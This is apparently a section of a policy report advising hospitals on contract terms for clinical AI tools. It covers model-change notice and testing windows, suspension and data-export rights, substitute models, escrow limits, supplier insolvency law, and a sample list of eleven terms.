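*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy these terms. Under the final clause, a supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to provide the new model alongside the old one before replacing it, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The buyer can then give both models the same cases and compare their answers. A hospital that only receives notice learns when the old model will disappear, but not whether the new one is safe to use. Zava also points out that "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee.

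This right is weaker when the supplier doesn't own the model. If another company retires it, the supplier has five business days to pass on the news and must make "best efforts" to provide the successor. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November, 61 days later. A hospital whose note-writing supplier took the full five business days would have heard on 7 October, with 54 days left. After a 30-day test, it would have had 24 days to fix any problems or find another product.

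OpenAI's service for running such tests was due to close on the same November day. A hospital should therefore keep its test cases and scoring method on its own computers.

The clause also requires notice within seven days when the supplier identifies a change that makes answers less accurate or weakens safeguards. Seven days is too long for clinical work. If a phone line used the model for 1,000 calls a day and the model began making serious errors in 10% of them, about 700 callers would get a dangerous answer before the notice was due. A hospital should ask for a contract that requires a phone call the same day, because the reporting duties in device law often don't apply to language models.

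A contract can also bar the supplier from changing the model version without the hospital's agreement, so that the hospital's test results remain valid for longer. This works well for software that the supplier controls, but a supplier that relies on another company's model can't keep this promise once that company retires the version. An unchanged version can also contain a security flaw, so the contract should allow urgent repairs and require the supplier to report them immediately.

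### Stopping and getting the data back

The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier resolved performance problems. A hospital needs the same right, but it should also check whether fees stop during a suspension. If they don't, a manager who also has to pay for extra staff may keep using a tool despite doubts about it. For a hospital that pays £240,000 a year, the fees for a six-week suspension would be almost £28,000.

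Suppliers can reasonably object if customers pause a tool just to save money, so a fair compromise is to stop charges only when the hospital pauses it for safety, security or legal reasons. If the AI is one function of a larger product, as Epic's sepsis model is, the hospital should also have the right to switch off that function alone.

GSA's March draft describes a usable data export well. It required the supplier to let agencies export their conversations, uploaded documents and knowledge bases in an open format that other software can read, such as JSON or XML. The export also had to include enough information about how the records were related for another system to rebuild them. A folder of 50,000 PDF files would not meet that test, even if it contained every record.

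For a clinical tool, the export should include the prompts and alert thresholds that the hospital has adjusted. It should also include each past input and output, with the date and model version, so that the hospital can do a look-back. European and British data protection law lets a hospital choose whether a supplier returns or deletes patients' personal data when a service ends, but it does not clearly entitle the hospital to the prompts, thresholds and version numbers.

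Waiting until the last day of the contract to export records is risky because a failing supplier may close before then. A monthly copy limits the loss to a few weeks of records. Monthly copies would also have reduced the harm when staff at the US health department lost access to their chats.

The final GSA clause requires suppliers to delete government data at the end of a contract, including any model they have adapted with those data, unless the government tells them otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but a hospital could lose material it needs if the supplier deletes everything before anyone has checked the export. The hospital should load the export into another system and test it before authorising the deletion in writing.

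### Keeping the service going during a move

Moving to a new tool usually takes longer than the notice period, so a contract can oblige the old supplier to continue for several months at the existing price. Without an agreed price, the supplier could charge far more, because the hospital cannot leave yet. The same term should cover help with the move from the supplier's engineers, who know how the tool connects to the hospital's records, and it can set their daily rate. Those engineers may have already found other jobs, so the hospital should also get written descriptions of every connection when the tool is installed and update them after each change.

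A supplier can also keep a *substitute model* connected and tested, ready to take over within hours. Doctors whose notes depended on Claude Fable 5 could have used one during the 18-day shutdown in June 2026. The substitute should come from a different company, because one order can cover all of a company's products, as the president's order in February did with Anthropic's. The supplier also has to keep testing the substitute on the hospital's own cases, because a year after the last test it will probably have changed its prompts and other software.

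The hospital first has to know which AI models its products contain. After the February order, Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) advised government contractors to check whether products they had bought from other companies contained Claude. Contractors would already have known if their contracts had required suppliers to name every AI model in their products. GSA's March draft required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing an AI provider.

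*Step-in rights* let a customer, or a company it appoints, temporarily run a service that the supplier is failing to provide. They suit services with their own staff and premises. With such rights, Rwanda's government might have been able to take over Babyl's call centre, provided it could pay the staff and keep the software running. Step-in rights are much less suitable for hosted AI, because a supplier may run a single system for hundreds of hospitals, and one hospital can't take it over without also taking charge of the other hospitals' data.

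An exit plan has to name who will do each of these jobs, and the hospital should test the plan. In a one-day test, staff could load the latest export into a spare system, time the switch to the substitute model and run a clinic without the tool. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to test exit plans for technology that supports their critical work. It covers many health insurers but not hospitals.

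These contract terms do not pay for people to do the work by hand. Without its tool, the invented urgent-care line could not handle 200 of its 1,000 daily calls. Handling those calls on paper would take 35 hours of staff time a day. At £25 an hour, permanent staff would cost about £319,000 a year, while temporary staff for an 18-day withdrawal would cost £15,750. An agreement with former staff or a staffing agency is much cheaper than employing people permanently, even with a yearly fee and regular training. It works only if those people are available at short notice, and they may not be if every hospital in the region has lost the same tool.

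How much each term helps depends on why the tool has gone:

| Term | The supplier retires the tool | The supplier becomes insolvent | The government bans the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice | Gives time to test a replacement | Often comes too late | Depends on the government |
| Regular data export | Makes the move easier | Protects everything up to the last copy | Protects everything up to the last copy |
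| Continued service | Covers the transfer | Lasts only while someone pays for it | Would usually break the law |
| Substitute model from another company | Can take over | Fails if the same supplier runs it | Works if the ban covers only the first model |
| Step-in rights | Rarely needed | Possible for staffed services, difficult for hosted AI | No use |
| Paid fallback staff | Help during the transfer | Keep the service going | Keep the service going |

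### Why escrow helps less with AI

Software escrow works best when a hospital already runs a program on its own servers. If the supplier fails, the escrow agent releases the source code (the human-readable version of the program), and the hospital can pay another company to maintain it. The hospital's copy keeps working in the meantime, so the hospital has months to find that company.

A hosted tool stops when the supplier's servers stop. To restart it, a hospital would need the code, the trained model, the prompts and settings, and computers that can run them. It would also have to reconnect the tool to its patient records. Some escrow agents offer access to the supplier's cloud account, which can save much of this work, but someone still has to pay the hosting bill and watch for faults.

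Escrow may be impossible for the most important part of the tool, the AI model. A company that builds a note-writing product on Claude sends text to Anthropic and receives an answer, so it has no copy of Claude to deposit. The escrow agent could release the company's code and prompts, but the hospital would need its own contract with Anthropic or another model provider to use them.

A risk model also needs a steady supply of live test results and vital signs in exactly the format it expects, and it can become less accurate if those data come to differ from the data it was developed on (dataset shift). A copy of the software deposited 18 months ago may no longer match the hospital's records system. TPP's errors with QRISK2 arose in the tool's handling of data, not in the formula.

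Specialist staff can't go into escrow either. Philips' heart-monitoring service depended on technicians who reviewed recordings, and a deep-learning model needs engineers who understand it. A hospital that changes a released medical device may also take on legal responsibilities that normally belong to the manufacturer.

Simple tools are better suited to escrow. The original Epic sepsis model was a weighted sum, so a competent team could rebuild it from a deposit containing its weights and a precise definition of each input. Whatever the tool, the hospital should ask the escrow agent to prove that it can build and run the software from the deposit alone, because an untested deposit may lack a password or an essential file.

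### What the law protects when a supplier is insolvent

In an American bankruptcy, the person managing the failed company's affairs can *reject* a contract that neither side has finished carrying out. The company then stops meeting its obligations under the contract, and the customer can claim damages but may receive very little. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code gives extra protection to customers with a licence to the company's intellectual property, which includes copyrighted software, patents and trade secrets.

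Such a customer can accept that the contract is over or keep its licence. If it keeps the licence, it can keep using the software as it existed when the bankruptcy began, for the rest of the contract and any extension it was entitled to. It must keep paying the licence fees in full, without deducting its losses. If the contract or a related escrow agreement entitles it to a copy of the software, the bankrupt company must not interfere with the customer getting that copy.

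Section 365(n) does not make the bankrupt company host, repair or update anything. It may still let a hospital that runs an image-reading program on its own servers keep the program working while it looks for a replacement, but it may be of no use to a hospital that logs in to a website. Many contracts for web-based tools provide access to a service without licensing the software, so it is unclear whether the section applies to them. A hospital can improve its position by having the contract grant an explicit software licence, with a right to a copy, and by paying for the licence separately from support. If the two fees are combined, the hospital could have to keep paying the full price without receiving support.

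England has no equivalent of section 365(n). An administrator, who runs an insolvent company in the hope of rescuing or selling it, can choose to stop performing a contract. The hospital can then claim damages as an ordinary creditor. A liquidator, who closes the company, can also *disclaim* an unprofitable contract, which ends the company's obligations under it. If the software's copyright is sold, the hospital's licence should still bind a buyer who knows about it, but the buyer does not automatically have to provide hosting or support.

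Under English law, a contract can let a hospital leave if its supplier becomes insolvent. American bankruptcy law generally makes such a term unenforceable, and a hospital may need the court's permission to end the contract at all. A British law of 2020 restricts suppliers from ending contracts with insolvent customers, but it would not help a hospital whose supplier has failed.

When a supplier fails, continued service often depends on someone paying for it. After the British IT company 2e2 failed in 2013, its administrators asked customers to help fund its data centre and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. A hospital with its own recent copy of the data could have refused to pay. Babylon's English patients kept their service because eMed bought the business, and no contract term could have guaranteed a buyer.

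### The price of demanding too much

Suppliers have the strongest case against heavy contract terms when those terms cover things they can't control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* discusses the March draft and imagines a company with 200 employees that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for an AI provider whose standard terms it had to accept without negotiation. It could sign and hope for the best, or leave the market to larger competitors. The final GSA clause is milder, but *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports an industry group's warning that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of government work. The group represents companies that would benefit from lighter terms, but small suppliers do lack power over Anthropic or Google.

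Demanding terms also raise prices. Suppose keeping a substitute model ready costs a supplier £60,000 a year. If one hospital with a £100,000 contract asks for this, its price might rise by 60%. If 20 such hospitals ask together, the cost is £3,000 each, or 3%. Hospitals can therefore get more protection by buying jointly, as NHS trusts often do, but they will then all depend on the same supplier.

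Promises to pay compensation do little to keep a service running. The final GSA clause limits a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the order when the government ends a contract because of the supplier's breach. If an agency placed a $400,000 order and spent $250,000 on replacing the tool, it could recover at most $100,000. A bankrupt supplier might pay nothing. Compensation claims from several customers at once could also bankrupt a small company, so that a problem with one product led to a closure affecting all its customers.

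Hospitals should ask for more protection when losing the tool would do more harm. For a tool that predicts which patients will miss appointments, a regular data export and a right to stop are probably enough. For a tool that sorts urgent calls, a tested substitute and paid fallback staff are worth considerable expense. In both cases, it makes sense to spend first on protection that the hospital holds itself, such as copies of its data and trained staff, because it can use these even if the supplier goes out of business.

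### How common such terms are

No published survey appears to count how many health AI contracts contain exit terms, or how many hospitals have tested them. Wang and Wang recommended agreeing such terms in advance but did not audit contracts. The frequency of these terms in public guidance is a poor indicator of how often they are agreed, since template clauses may be left out of signed contracts.

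Researchers could go through the contracts that public bodies have published and count how many let the hospital stop using the tool without charge, require exports and name the underlying model. They would still have to ask hospitals whether anyone had ever loaded an export into another system or worked a shift without the tool.

### A sample set of terms

A hospital could give its lawyers the following terms as a starting point. The time periods are suggestions, and the sixth and seventh terms are worth their cost only for a tool that the service urgently needs.

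1. The supplier will name every AI model in the tool, its version and the company that provides it. It will give 90 days' notice before changing any of them, except for urgent repairs. If another company retires a model, the supplier will tell the hospital within one working day.
2. The hospital may test a new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days, using its own cases, and may end the contract without charge if the new version fails.
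3. The hospital may switch off the tool at any time. It will pay nothing while the tool is off for safety, security or legal reasons.
4. The supplier will phone the hospital on the day it learns of a fault that could harm patients. Within two working days it will explain the fault and list the patients who may be affected.
5. Every month the supplier will send the hospital a copy of its data, prompts, settings and logs, in a format that the hospital has successfully loaded into another system. The logs will show the input, output, date and model version for each case.
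6. The supplier will keep a substitute model from another company ready to use, and will test it on the hospital's cases twice a year.
7. If the supplier stops providing the service, the hospital may run its own copy of the software and hire others to maintain it. An escrow agent will hold everything needed for this and will prove once a year that the copy works. The supplier will list any part that it cannot deposit.
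8. When the contract ends, the supplier will continue the service for up to six months at the same price if the hospital asks. It will help with the move at the daily rates in the contract.
9. The supplier will delete the hospital's data only after the hospital has confirmed in writing that its own copy works.
10. The hospital will pay monthly, after receiving the service, so that it never has a year's fees tied up in a company that fails.
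11. Once a year, the hospital and the supplier will spend a day testing the exit plan. The hospital will set aside money each year for this test, for staff training and for extra people to do the work by hand.
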